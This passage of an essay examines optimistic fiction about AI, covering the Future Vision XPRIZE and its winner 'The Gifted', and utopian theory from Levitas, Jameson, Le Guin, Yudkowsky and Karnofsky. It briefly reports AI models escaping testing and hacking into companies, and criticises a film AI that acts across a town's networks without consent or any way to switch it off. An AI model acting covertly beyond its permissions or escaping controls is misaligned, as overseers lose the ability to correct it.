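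The theory suits a tower well because its builders can agree on the height, divide up the work and measure their progress. They also need less from the public than Polak did, since a few thousand engineers and a patient investor would be enough. But Stephenson was describing a lack of ambition, and the people building AI in 2026 have plenty. Legislators and voters, who have to decide what the technology may do, are the ones who lack a shared picture. A story would have to give them a goal as definite as a tower. Emrys's river networks come closer to this than most, but even her reviewers disagree about how the voting works.

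### The Terminator problem

Staff at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on dangers from AI for years, object that frightening films make people afraid of the wrong thing. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures program, recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute first took up AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". She said people picture a machine with a scheming soul, whereas real AI systems have no malevolence. Someone watching for malice could miss a system that does harm while carrying out an ordinary task.

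Javorsky said that "you can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine," and that people can't steer towards good futures they aren't imagining either. Besides its worldbuilding contest, the institute partnered with Hollywood, Health & Society, which works with screenwriters, on a contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI. The first winner is set in a town where AI serves every resident equally, but its plot still relies on a crime, the first murder in a generation, which shakes the residents' confidence.

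In the same article, Nina Beguš, an AI researcher at Berkeley, asked for fiction that considers "machines for what they are". Optimism alone doesn't meet that demand. A kindly robot with a human personality may be as misleading as the Terminator, since both lead people to look for a character inside the machine.

Some argue that stories also affect AI directly. The blurb for *AI learned to be a villain from Hollywood*, a podcast interview with XPRIZE founder Peter Diamandis, points out that companies now train AI on the dystopian stories people have written about it. Scientific American reports that researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that people who expect a chatbot to be manipulative tend to draw hostile answers from it. That study looked at effects within a conversation, and it does not establish that a few thousand hopeful trailers would change the behavior of a model trained on a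 century of fiction.

### The argument step by step

Put together, the case for optimistic fiction about AI depends on six claims:

1. The public has vivid pictures of AI going wrong and few of AI going well.
2. Stories can supply the missing pictures.
3. People who can picture a good future will come to think it is attainable.
4. People who think it is attainable will work towards it.
5. If enough people work towards the same picture, companies and governments will build something like it.
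6. The future in the picture is good for the people who will have to live in it.

Not every argument depends on all six. Stephenson's doesn't depend on the general public, provided that engineers adopt the picture of the future. Javorsky's remark about imagining risks would hold even if no reader became more hopeful. Polak's argument relies on nearly all six, and so does Diamandis's. *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that if bad futures are the only ones people see, "why would you want to live there?"

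The claims can also fail in different ways. A story might be memorable but leave its readers as pessimistic as before. It might make them so optimistic that they see no need to act. A movement could also build the society a story describes, then find that the story didn't account for who would do necessary work such as cleaning.

### The Future Vision XPRIZE

Diamandis launched the Future Vision XPRIZE in March 2026 with Google and Range Media Partners, a talent management company. He complained to the Observer that Hollywood's films of the past couple of decades were all dystopian. He wanted more stories like *Star Trek*, in which people and technology work together, and he recruited Rod Roddenberry, the son of the show's creator, as a supporter.

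XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* asked for "compelling, hopeful visions of humanity's technology-enabled future". Each entrant submitted a three-minute film or trailer, made by any method, including AI, and a written treatment of up to twelve pages. Descriptions of the contest differed on how much danger a hopeful film could include. Kelley, a speaker on innovation who followed the contest, thought it permitted real danger as long as humanity "still figures something out". Internshala's *Sci-Fi film competition*, a notice for would-be entrants, described the mission as showing AI as the main cause of abundance and "not as an existential threat". A film about people who narrowly prevent an AI disaster would fit Kelley's description but might not fit Internshala's.

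Sources differ on the terms of the $2.5 million main prize. XPRIZE called it "production funding", and Moonshots' *An invitation from befores & afters*, the page for the event at which the finalists competed, called it a grant. Kelley and Mega (2026), in *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE*, both describe it as an equity investment, which gives whoever provides the money a share of the film's earnings. The Moonshots page supports this reading, since it invites the public to invest "alongside us" through the platform Republic Film, hoping to raise at least another $1 million. So about 70% of a $3.5 million contest is a stake in a commercial film. The prize is also a small budget for science fiction, compared with the roughly $6.4 million that *The Terminator* cost in 1984.

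Range, XPRIZE and Google chose fifty official selections from the more than 2,500 entries, according to Kelley. In an undated update to its launch announcement, XPRIZE acknowledged complaints about the judging and the content of some videos. It removed videos it considered inconsistent with its values and explained that a partner was managing the review. XPRIZE had played no direct role in judging until then, but it promised to take an active part in the final phases.

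XPRIZE (2026) announced four judges in August: Stephenson, Roddenberry, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and Mira Lane, a vice president at Google. Mega also lists John Zissimos of Salesforce on the panel that saw the finalists in Los Angeles on 25 September. Three of the five judges had ties to the contest's backers: Google was a partner, Salesforce was the presenting sponsor, and XPRIZE had thanked Roddenberry for financial support. Diamandis hosted the event but did not judge.

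The contest has mostly tested the claim that stories can supply the missing pictures of good futures. Thousands of people were willing to make them, and AI tools helped by lowering the cost of a convincing trailer. The effect on viewers is harder to judge. XPRIZE made its name with a $10 million prize for a private spaceflight, which a team won in 2004, and anyone could check whether the spacecraft had reached the required height. There is no comparable way to measure hope. The closest thing was an audience award, for which voters saw two films at a time and chose the future they preferred. The award measured which of two trailers appealed more to people who had visited the site to vote, but not what those people did afterward.

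### "The Gifted"

The winner of the Future Vision XPRIZE, announced in September, was "The Gifted", by an independent filmmaker who works under the name Jeff Synthesized. In the film, an 11-year-old boy tries to rebuild his dead mother from her texts, her voice and her diary. Mega writes that the resulting AI begins to affect the world in unexpected ways. According to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), which draws on Google's announcement, something emerges across the town's networks that "quietly cares for his entire community". The film also won the audience vote.

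The idea is touching, but it would be a strange way to run a town. Neither account of the trailer's plot mentions anyone in the community agreeing to the AI's care, or anyone who could inspect the AI or switch it off. A child made it from a diary whose author could not give permission. It presumably has to know a lot about everybody to look after them. The word "quietly" is meant to reassure, but a resident who found out afterwards might be most worried that the AI had been acting without their knowledge.

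Banks's citizens also depend on the goodwill of machines, but they know the machines are there and can vote on what the machines do. The AI in "The Gifted" is kind, but it is more like the systems Finn described, which also got into networks without their owners' permission. If Diamandis is right that models learn from the stories in their training data, this is an odd lesson to give them.

The judges rewarded the trailer for a hopeful vision of a technological future, but the hope in it comes from a loving machine. In Polak's terms, it offers plenty of essence optimism, but only the boy has any influence. A three-minute trailer has little room for a town meeting, but the feature film could include one. The townspeople might discover the AI halfway through and have to decide whether to keep it, which would make a better film and a better guide to policy.

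The winning trailer, which Mega calls "AI-made", conflicts less than it seems to with what Diamandis had asked for. Six months earlier, he had told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he was not looking for films that AI had written and made "without a human in the loop", and the resulting article said that the films must be human, not AI-driven. Jeff Synthesized developed the trailer alone, from what Google's announcement calls a deeply personal story. By any ordinary standard, that puts a human in the loop, which is all that Diamandis had demanded.

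The result shows how well the contest suited Google, one of its backers. Google recommended its own video tool, Flow, in the launch announcement, and the winner demonstrates that one person with AI tools can beat more than 2,500 rivals to a film deal. This would have been good publicity for generative AI whatever the film was about.

### The charge of advertising

Daniel Pinchbeck, a writer who entered the contest, made the accusation most plainly. Pinchbeck's essay *NUMINA*, named after the entry, calls the contest "marketing designed to promote the possible benefits of technology and AI" at a time of rapidly growing discontent. Pinchbeck entered anyway, using generative AI tools, after years of frustration with institutions that would not fund the work.

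The list of backers lends the charge some support. Besides Google and Salesforce, both of which sell AI, Moonshots names the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz and Cathie Wood, whose firm ARK Invest buys shares in technology companies. All of them gain if the public worries less about AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reported the launch alongside news of layoffs linked to AI, including 4,000 at the payments company Block, and Diamandis saw people's growing fear of technology as a reason for the prize. People who fear for their jobs may be right, and a film that calms them does not make their jobs safer.

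The organisers have not answered the accusation directly, but their case for the contest amounts to a reply. The Moonshots page calls the abundance of ruined cities in fiction "a failure of imagination, and an expensive one", because people build what they have first seen in stories. It defines optimism as believing that problems are solvable and being willing to solve them. This is close to Polak's influence optimism and demands more than cheerfulness. Google said, more practically, that it wanted to lower the barriers for new filmmakers.

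These are fair points, and an interested sponsor can still pay for something true. Advertisers also paid for the original *Star Trek*, but they sold household goods and had no stake in whether viewers trusted a ship's computer. A better test is whether a sponsor would pay for a good future in which it had lost something. In Pinchbeck's "NUMINA", AI has become a shared civic resource that no corporation or government owns. The rules allowed this, so the backers did not control what people imagined. They had much more control over which imagined world would become a film, first through the choice of the fifty selections and then through the panel. "NUMINA" was not among the five finalists, but its plot also involves giant caterpillars who guard the secret of time, so its politics may have had nothing to do with it.

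The Future of Life Institute also has an interest, since it campaigns for a particular view of AI risk and would like stories that support that view. But it doesn't sell AI models, so its backing shows that people who sell them aren't the only ones who want better AI stories. The institute risks making the public less willing to listen to its warnings if people see plenty of attractive AI futures.

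### Whose good future

Filmmakers without commercial motives can still have a narrow idea of who benefits. Contest organisers tend to write about what "humanity" will gain, as though everyone would gain together. In one of the television scripts described in Scientific American, AI moves all manufacturing and heavy infrastructure off Earth so that its ecosystems can recover. This sounds like pure gain in a country that imports most of its goods, but Bangladesh earns more than four-fifths of its export income from clothing. A writer in Dhaka would probably ask who owns the factories in orbit and what several million garment workers are doing now.

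Anyone in the world could enter the XPRIZE, and cheap AI tools help a filmmaker in Lagos who has no studio. But the selectors still decided what counted as hopeful, and they were American companies, an American foundation and judges who work in the United States. Their taste matters as well as their nationality. Pinchbeck cites a report that Diamandis thinks humans "behave better when they're being watched", an idea Pinchbeck finds hideous. The two would disagree about whether a town under the constant care of an AI was a utopia or a dystopia.

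In 2021, Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination, the home of Project Hieroglyph, appointed four Climate Imagination Fellows to write hopeful stories about climate change in places they knew well. The fellows were Xia Jia from China, Libia Brenda from Mexico, Hannah Onoguwe from Nigeria and Vandana Singh, who grew up in India and teaches physics in the United States. Their work grew into *Climate Imagination* (2025), an anthology of fiction, essays and art with contributors from seventeen countries.

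The money came from the ClimateWorks Foundation, which makes grants for climate projects. ClimateWorks is no more neutral about climate action than Google is about AI, but it doesn't sell climate technology. The larger difference is that XPRIZE entrants compete to have one future chosen over all the others, whereas the fellows could each describe what a good outcome would mean in a particular place, without anyone having to rank a Nigerian future against a Mexican one. The editors in Arizona still chose the contributors and published the book in English, so the centre kept some control.

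This is fairer, but it gives up part of what Polak and Stephenson wanted. Their arguments depend on many people sharing one picture, and an anthology from seventeen countries offers dozens, to a much smaller audience than a feature film might reach. For climate change this may not matter much, since a town on the Niger Delta and a village in Mexico can adapt differently without interfering with each other. With AI, the two places may well use the same model from the same company. Their writers could still imagine different schools and clinics for it to work in, but at some point they would have to agree on what the model is allowed to do.

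## The case for fiction that questions its own utopia

Some scholars of utopia think this fiction is most useful when it starts arguments, such as the one writers from seventeen countries would have over what an AI model is allowed to do. They think a utopia makes the present look like one of many possible arrangements, which people could change. Even readers who object to half of Bellamy's socialist America spend several hours imagining a society without private employers.

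### Compensation, criticism and change

The British sociologist Ruth Levitas developed a version of this view in *The Concept of Utopia* (1990). She identified three functions of utopias: compensation, criticism and change. Suppose a warehouse worker daydreams about a world without drudgery. The daydream is compensation if it only makes her shift bearable. It becomes criticism if she starts to ask why the warehouse runs as it does, and it contributes to change if she and her colleagues then campaign for shorter hours. The functions are distinct enough that the psychologists Fernando, Burden and colleagues could test them in *Functions of Utopia* (2018).

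According to Moylan's review of the book in *Utopian Studies* (1992), Levitas connected criticism with desire and change with hope. People can nearly always want something better, but they hope only when they see some possibility of getting it. She therefore defined utopia by desire. Without hope, though, desire easily turns into compensation. Anyone who commissions cheerful films about AI runs this risk, because viewers with no say over the technology may enjoy a trailer about abundance the way the warehouse worker enjoys her daydream.

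In *Where there is no vision, the people perish* (2017), Levitas described utopia as a method, and most utopias as hypotheses rather than plans. The method has three modes. In the architectural mode, a writer describes a society's institutions in enough detail for readers to see how they fit together. Readers can then object to parts of it, such as the slavery in More's *Utopia*, or ask what the author left out. In the archaeological mode, a critic identifies the utopia implicit in a speech or political programme. The ontological mode concerns what an imagined society assumes about human beings and what makes them happy.

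The archaeological mode is useful for reading technology executives, who seldom describe a whole society. Musk's prediction that money will not matter in 2036 implies a whole society, and a critic can ask what people in it do all day and who settles their disputes.

Levitas expects every utopia to fail as a plan, because its author cannot escape the concerns of the time, and she sees this as a strength. She argued in *The Imaginary Reconstitution of Society* (2007) that the danger of totalitarianism comes mainly from treating utopia as a goal. Advising readers against this is reasonable, but a writer cannot make them follow the advice. Bellamy's admirers founded a political movement on what Levitas would call a hypothesis. Her method also gives legislators no way to decide when to stop discussing hypotheses and pass a law, as they eventually must.

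### Jameson on what utopias leave out

Moylan based his idea of the critical utopia on novels by Russ, Le Guin, Piercy and Samuel R. Delany, which he studied in *Demand the Impossible* (1986). These writers include arguments about utopia in their stories. Moylan agreed with much of Levitas's book but complained that she paid too little attention to form. He also objected to her remark that people sometimes meet their desires "merely in fantasy", because he thought fantasy could help change a society.

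The American Marxist critic Fredric Jameson was much more pessimistic about what writers can imagine. In *Progress Versus Utopia; or, Can We Imagine the Future?* (1982), he argued that science fiction lets people see their own time as the distant past of some other society, so that supermarkets and missile bases no longer look permanent. He rejected the common idea that the genre prepares people for rapid change. But he thought its "deepest vocation" is to show that people cannot really imagine a different future, and that it manages "to succeed by failure".

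Jameson's example was Ivan Efremov's *Andromeda* (1958), a Soviet novel about a peaceful, classless world. One of its administrators becomes deeply depressed and recovers through physical labour at a remote ocean station. His successor causes a fatal accident and spends time on the "island of oblivion", where this society sends its offenders. Jameson thought Efremov could not solve the problems of mental illness and punishment within his harmonious world, and so moved them offshore. The same reading applies to Banks, who had a drone follow a murderer in the Culture for life but said little about their relationship.

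In a later essay, *The Politics of Utopia* (2004), Jameson began with More's book and then made a utopian demand of his own. He chose full employment everywhere in the world as the single reform that would transform the present economy. He admitted that the argument is circular, since the economy would have to change before it could provide the jobs. But someone who takes the demand seriously can ask how far crime, boredom or war comes from a society that has no use for many of its members. Jameson also included racism and sexism, which may be too much to attribute to unemployment.

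In the same essay, Jameson wrote that utopia is "most authentic when we cannot imagine it". This claim is hard to disprove. If a novelist describes a good society convincingly, Jameson can say that the description reflects the writer's class, and if the novelist fails, he can say that the failure confirms his theory. Levitas is more useful to anyone designing an institution, because she wants concrete detail and expects to learn from its flaws.

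Utopian writers often contradict each other. Some want everyone to have work and others want to abolish it, and some prefer the city and others the country. Jameson thought each vision was most valuable for what it exposes in its opposite, so he advised against choosing a side or looking for a compromise. Reading Chambers alongside Banks makes it easier to notice how little Banks's people need to do, and how little the people of Chambers's Panga could do about a rare cancer.

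### Le Guin against the planned utopia

Ursula K. Le Guin distrusted utopian planning. In a 1982 lecture, *A Non-Euclidean View of California as a Cold Place to Be*, she attacked the "euclidean" utopia. That adjective comes from Dostoyevsky, by way of the critic Robert Elliott, and refers to a mind that wants to regulate all of life by reason and make people happy no matter what must be sacrificed.

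Le Guin's first objection was that planners treat the place they want to improve as empty. American settlers saw California as a wilderness to tame, although its inhabitants had already named every hill and creek. She also doubted that a planner could tolerate people who were already satisfied. When a teacher in Texas asked his students how they would turn the city of Arlington into a utopia, one woman asked what to do if she believed it was one. "What do you do with her in Walden Two?" Le Guin asked. Walden Two is the community that the psychologist B. F. Skinner designed on behaviourist principles in a 1948 novel.

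Le Guin then turned to the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who had suggested that automation might take over the work of progress and leave human society free to live in a stable, unhurried way. She compared this to a superfast train with perfectly calm dining cars, and asked who was in the engineer's seat, whether the train was on automatic, and "Who wrote the program". The Cambridge team's Core Central closely fits this description.

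Ursula K. Le Guin thought technology could make life materially easier and did not want people to smash their typewriters, but she could not imagine how any further advance would produce a society content to live within its means. She hoped for a "yin" utopia that was participatory, cool and yielding, and later tried to write one in *Always Coming Home*. In *Ursula K. Le Guin Explains How to Build a New Kind of Utopia*, an extract from a 2017 book, she was still asking whether a yin utopia was a contradiction, since all the familiar utopias need control to work.

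Jameson thought this distrust of planning could serve conservatives. In Le Guin's *The Lathe of Heaven* (1971), a man's dreams change reality, and his psychiatrist uses them to improve the world, with monstrous side effects. Jameson admired the novel but compared its politics to Edmund Burke's warnings against remaking society. He called her story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child, a "nasty little fable".

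Their dispute matters for AI because both kinds of caution can do harm. A government that writes one plan for everyone may harm people who were living well without it. If no one else plans, the companies that build the models will still make their own plans. Levitas shares Le Guin's dislike of blueprints but also wants a tax on wealth and large cuts in carbon emissions and global inequality, which seem hard to achieve without a good deal of planning.

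### Work postings in *The Dispossessed*

In *The Dispossessed*, Le Guin had already imagined a society that tries to plan without ruling. The anarchists on the moon Anarres have no government, money or laws. Their world is dry and poor, and somebody has to plant trees and clean the latrines. The syndicates that run farms, mills and laboratories list the jobs they need done, and people register their skills and preferences. Computers at the Division of Labour, or Divlab, then match people to jobs and offer each person a posting. The founders knew that putting these computers in one city was a lasting danger to an anarchist society, and they expected people to keep watch.

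Nobody on Anarres has to accept a work posting. There are no police to enforce one, and people draw food and a bed from common stores whether or not they work. But the neighbours may mock someone who never works, beat him up, or take his name off the list at the dining hall so that he has to cook and eat alone. Eventually he moves on to another town.

This is harder to accept when it happens to people who are not lazy. During a long drought, Divlab sends the physicist Shevek away to do manual labour. According to EBSCO's summary *The Dispossessed by Ursula K. Le Guin*, he returns to find that Divlab has reassigned his partner, Takver, to a distant laboratory. They spend four years apart. Either of them could have refused, but people were going hungry, and on Anarres it has become shameful to turn down a posting. Shevek comes to believe that his people now obey rather than co-operate.

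Others have power without holding office. Sabul, the senior physicist at Shevek's institute, influences what gets printed and insists on sharing the credit for Shevek's work. When Shevek returns from the drought, his place at the institute is gone. Divlab's computers can match people only to jobs that somebody has listed, so Sabul does not need to tamper with them. Shevek's friend Tirin writes a play that offends people. He then gets one manual posting after another, though nobody can prove that these are a punishment, and ends up in an asylum.

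The computers never break down or give false information. A story about a flawless utopia would describe only the efficient system and the right to refuse. Le Guin also showed how the system affects people's lives, so her readers can see that the right to refuse means little without knowing how many people use it and what happens to them afterwards. For example, a hospital might let its doctors overrule a diagnostic program but require a written explanation each time and blame the doctor personally for any mistake. The doctors would formally be in charge but would hardly ever overrule the program.

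Without law, it is also harder to know who made a decision and where to challenge it. Commander Data gets a hearing when Starfleet wants to take him apart, but Tirin, whose only offence was an unpopular play, has nothing to appeal against because nobody ordered him to do anything. Le Guin subjects him to the same social disapproval that Banks treated as a mild and rather funny substitute for law in the Culture.

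The drought also makes it harder to object to postings, because each one has a good reason behind it and the administrators keep some of the powers they gained in earlier emergencies. Later in the famine, Shevek takes a job drawing up lists that determine who gets less food, then quits, and somebody else takes over. An individual's refusal may save his conscience, but it does not change the system unless others refuse too. Shevek and his friends therefore start a syndicate to print what they like and talk to people on the planet their ancestors left. Many people hate them for it, though no rule forbids it.

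Le Guin herself criticized *The Dispossessed* in her lecture, pointing out that a woman founded its utopia but a male hero, Shevek, dominates the story. The novel has a more serious limitation as a guide to AI, because the computers at Divlab, the office that assigns work, only sort lists. A system that learned from experience might send Shevek more of the worst jobs because he rarely refuses, without anyone deciding that it should.

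### Whether doubt can inspire anyone

Some recent writers want to keep this honesty about what is wrong while giving readers more encouragement. In her book *Zukunft ohne Angst* (Future Without Fear), the political scientist Isabella Hermann argues for "anti-dystopias," stories that start from present dangers and follow people who work against them, but don't have to end in a perfect society. Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future* would qualify.

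In *Exploring technologies through imaginary worlds* (2026), Mehnert, Hermann and their colleagues distinguish two ways of reading science fiction. A reader can take an imagined future as a real possibility or as an exaggerated picture of present problems. Hermann warns that people who take fictional AI too literally may overlook biased algorithms and surveillance. On the second reading, it hardly matters that Divlab's computers are out of date, because Le Guin was writing about how people treat one another when a machine assigns the work.

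One objection to this kind of fiction is that few people will work for a future whose author has misgivings about it. Anarres, the anarchist society in Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*, has famine, spiteful professors and little food even in good years, which would make it hard to promote as a goal.

The blogger Noah Smith made a related criticism of the stories from Project Hieroglyph. In Noahpinion's *What makes an "optimistic" vision of the future?*, he judged that most of them failed to provide the positive vision Stephenson had called for. He objected to the inequality in the stories, not to the writers having too many doubts. In these stories, self-driving trucks put truckers out of work, or engineers build a tower into space while the staff of the bar halfway up still struggle to get by. Smith thinks an optimistic future needs material abundance, broadly shared prosperity and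 power, and people who can improve things by their own effort.

A critical utopia can avoid the fault Smith found. In the stories he disliked, the bar staff's low pay is part of the background, carried over from the present. Le Guin made the unfairness of the postings a large part of the story on Anarres, and it helps drive Shevek and his friends to start their syndicate. Anarres completely fails Smith's test of abundance, but it does well on equality, and the syndicate is the kind of effort he asks for. He also prefers futures that people keep improving to utopias that settle into "comfortable stasis". One of his readers replied that *Deep Space Nine* is the most optimistic *Star Trek* series because its writers made the Federation argue for its values among people who opposed them or didn't care.

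This answers Smith better than it answers Diamandis. Many people want abundance, and telling them that the dusty moon in *The Dispossessed* is more thought-provoking won't persuade them otherwise. The novel didn't start a movement as Bellamy's did. But a legislator drafting rules for software that assigns shifts to nurses doesn't need inspiration, and would find Shevek's four-year separation from Takver more helpful than anything in Bellamy.

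## The case that fiction is a poor guide to AI

Several writers think fiction is a poor guide to AI because its events are invented. Le Guin decided that Divlab would separate Shevek and Takver for four years, and she could as easily have kept them together, so a legislator who draws a lesson from their separation is relying on a novelist's choice rather than on something that happened. Other writers object to the kinds of story people tell. These critics disagree about whether the public needs careful forecasts, more realistic stories or better warnings instead.

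### Stories as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than twenty years, coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people usually answered with the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

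Yudkowsky thinks people treat these films like history, as if the events had happened on another planet similar to Earth, though hardly anyone takes them for prophecies. He once did the same with a Vernor Vinge novel. Someone cited one of its characters as a sign that linking brains to computers would not make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a person who did not exist.

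Writers choose events because they make a good story. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, since they "wouldn't be much fun to watch".

Films can make a dramatic future seem much more likely than it is. Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely futures with advanced AI, and robots go to war with people in 1,000 of them. Studios prefer stories about war, so they film eight of those futures and only twelve of the others. Someone who watches all twenty films sees a robot war in 40% of them, although the chance of one is 1%.

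Each detail in a film makes its plot less likely still. If the chance of a robot war is 1%, one in five such wars begins at a hacked missile base, and people win one in ten of those, the chance of the whole plot is one in 5,000. Yet people often find a detailed account more believable than a vague one, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

More cheerful films would change what viewers see but not these odds. Yudkowsky also doubts that readers can correct for a story's known distortions, because a novelist has to pick one outcome and cannot write "I don't know". His example of what a novelist cannot write is a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%.

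In his view, most of the harm happens before anyone estimates a probability. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. In his example, a claim as specific as the plot of *The Matrix* starts at odds of one to 2¹⁰⁰, so it needs about 100 bits of evidence. The first 98 bits bring the odds to one to four, and seven more bring them to 32 to one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to find a possibility worth considering, and someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step.

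A story can still suggest a possibility nobody had thought of, even if it doesn't help us judge how likely that possibility is. The novelist David Brin wrote in *The Self-Preventing Prophecy* that he was much more interested in exploring possibilities than likelihoods. Most of the Hungarian students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed also treated science fiction more as a thought experiment than a forecast. The legislator could likewise take a question from *The Dispossessed*, such as what happens to people who keep refusing their postings, and look for the answer in the records of real hospitals.

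### Why described utopias put readers off

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that nearly every attempt to describe a much better world makes it sound unappealing, though he would like people to think more about how good the future could be. He collected utopias from existing books, wrote some himself and asked several hundred people to rate the most promising ones. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5. He also attended the annual conference of the Society for Utopian Studies, where much of the talk was about dystopia.

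Karnofsky thinks utopias tend to sound dull because their authors remove the conflict that people need for jokes, friendship and a sense of achievement. They also sound homogeneous, because an author can describe only a few ways of living in detail, and readers who imagine everyone living that way suspect that people are being forced to. A world that differs too much from the reader's own also feels alien, even if it is better. He suspects that people from a thousand years ago would have taken an accurate description of today's world for a horrible dystopia.

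Karnofsky's main example is Walden Two, the planned community that Le Guin also attacked. Its members work about four hours a day, choose a new workplace whenever they like and spend the rest of their time on music, chess or tennis. He admits that each sentence of the description sounds like an improvement for most people, but he still pictures fake smiles and half-hearted tennis games. When he learns that the community raises its children collectively and discourages people from thanking one another, it reminds him of *Brave New World*.

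An author can avoid this by being vague. The description that scored best in Karnofsky's survey was of a society where people could do anything that did not interfere with others, and everyone could afford what they wanted. He had not expected it to win, because most of the respondents were on the political left. His own government-centred utopia did very badly. But a society described so vaguely is hard to picture, and so makes a poor subject for a film.

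*Actually possible* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a similar choice between "concrete" utopias, which often look like the present with a few changes, and "sublime" ones, which are supposed to be beyond human understanding and can leave readers unmoved. Carlsmith suggests starting from the best moments of one's own life and imagining how much further they could go. This may help a reader imagine being happier, but it doesn't show who should control an AI model.

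Karnofsky's survey is weaker evidence than his examples. An average a little below 4 could mean mild approval, so the ratings show a lack of enthusiasm more than disgust. The respondents also read short descriptions, whereas a novelist has hundreds of pages to let characters complain. Karnofsky considers *Star Trek* and the Culture novels the most successful utopias of recent times, and notes that most of their action takes place where an advanced society meets a hostile one. Le Guin, however, found enough conflict for a novel within Anarres.

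If Karnofsky is right, people who want to rally the public behind one attractive future have the most to worry about. Levitas would be less troubled, because in her view a reader who dislikes a utopia and can say why has used it properly. Karnofsky does not think anyone should give up either. He blames the difficulty of describing a utopia, not the idea of one, and in *Visualizing Utopia* he went on to propose a way of picturing one that tries to avoid all three faults.

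### The realistic stories that are missing

Some academics who study how people talk about AI would rather see stories about its ordinary uses. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling held online interviews in the summer of 2020 with 25 scholars in fields including computing, literature, education and AI ethics. The researchers asked which stories about AI are common, how these differ from reality, who tells them, who appears in them and which are missing, then coded the answers by theme.

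The scholars thought the familiar stories about AI were at two extremes. In the optimistic ones, AI solves every problem or works like magic. In the pessimistic ones, a superintelligence takes over, or AI threatens a person's job or safety. They mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They blamed the media, science fiction writers and large technology companies, all of which profit from attention. One scientist proposed testing any story about AI by replacing "AI" with "software" and seeing whether it still makes sense. The *Star Trek* story in which the android Commander Data tries to resign from Starfleet would probably fail this test.

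When the interviewers asked what was missing from stories about AI, over half of the scholars mentioned art and creativity, especially AI as a tool for people who write or make music. Others wanted stories about medicine, science, farming, heating systems and the post. One pointed out that AI does much of its useful work in factories and supply chains, which storytellers rarely write about. Another said, "A lot of the stories about AI are going to be boring stories." A third spoke of a "story crisis". Chubb and colleagues used that phrase in their subtitle but doubted that "crisis" was the right word for something so long-standing.

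The interviews record what specialists believed about the stories in circulation. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they did not count the stories. The specialists were not opposed to hope. One regretted that young people have so few stories of abundance, leisure and new freedoms. Another, whose eyesight was too poor for driving, longed for a self-driving car, while this person's partner distrusted computers and hated the idea. A writer could turn that couple's situation into a good story that is both hopeful and realistic.

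*Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) offers terms for the same complaint. In a strong AI narrative, AI has humanlike or superhuman faculties, such as consciousness. A weak AI narrative is about what existing systems do and the consequences of using them. "Weak" describes the technology, and a weak narrative can still be very influential. Fiction can be either kind. Steven Soderbergh's thriller *Kimi* (2022), for example, is a weak AI narrative about a voice assistant and the surveillance it makes possible.

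News reports can also carry strong narratives. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who was checking the chatbot LaMDA for hate speech, became convinced it was sentient. He compared it to a child of seven or eight who knew physics. After the *Washington Post* published his story, Google fired him and denied the claim, but the press went on debating whether language models were close to humanlike intelligence. Bory and colleagues fear that such debates draw attention and money away from addressing harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, fake images and the use of artists' work without permission.

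Bory and colleagues' evidence from politics is less alarming. A draft report from a European Parliament committee suggested thinking of AI as a fifth element, after air, earth, water and fire. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead lists specific high-risk uses in areas such as education, public services and border control. The researchers repeatedly found strong narratives in the introductions to policy and weak ones in the rules. If so, the strong narratives did not stop officials from writing sober laws, and may have helped bring the subject to their attention.

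The larger difficulty is that what counts as realistic has changed. Bory and colleagues assumed that every existing AI system was narrow, able to work only in a particular domain. Rehak, who wants the public to see AI as a tool under human direction, considered this beyond doubt in *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025). One of the scholars interviewed in 2020 had called the idea that AI could substitute for people "Absolute nonsense!" Since then, Levent Alpöge has proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, and AI models have escaped from testing and hacked into companies in the incidents Finn described. A realistic story about a software firm in 2026 might have to include an AI that escapes its controls, which a few years earlier would have looked like a typical strong narrative.

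The advice to write about real systems is still good, but writers have mostly not followed it. The AI researcher and novelist Max Harms says there are "approximately zero" stories grounded in today's AI. He complains that even recent stories usually make the AI behave like a slightly odd human.

In a more direct reply to Chubb and colleagues, Vicsek and Pinter agree that stories are missing but think the missing ones need more utopian ambition. When their students tried to imagine a very good future, they mostly described smart homes and robots that did the washing-up. These were already weak AI narratives, modest and close to the present. More stories about heating systems would not have helped the students imagine a better way of organising society, though they might have helped them notice who controls those systems.

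### Warnings that prevent themselves

David Brin thinks frightening stories have done more good than hopeful ones. In *George Orwell and the Self-Preventing Prophecy*, which he wrote for a 1999 conference and later revised, he argues that *Nineteen Eighty-Four* may have helped prevent the future it describes. Orwell showed millions of readers what total surveillance would be like, and they became determined to resist it. Brin calls such a work a self-preventing prophecy. His other examples include films about accidental nuclear war, such as *Dr. Strangelove*, and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a nonfiction book about pesticides.

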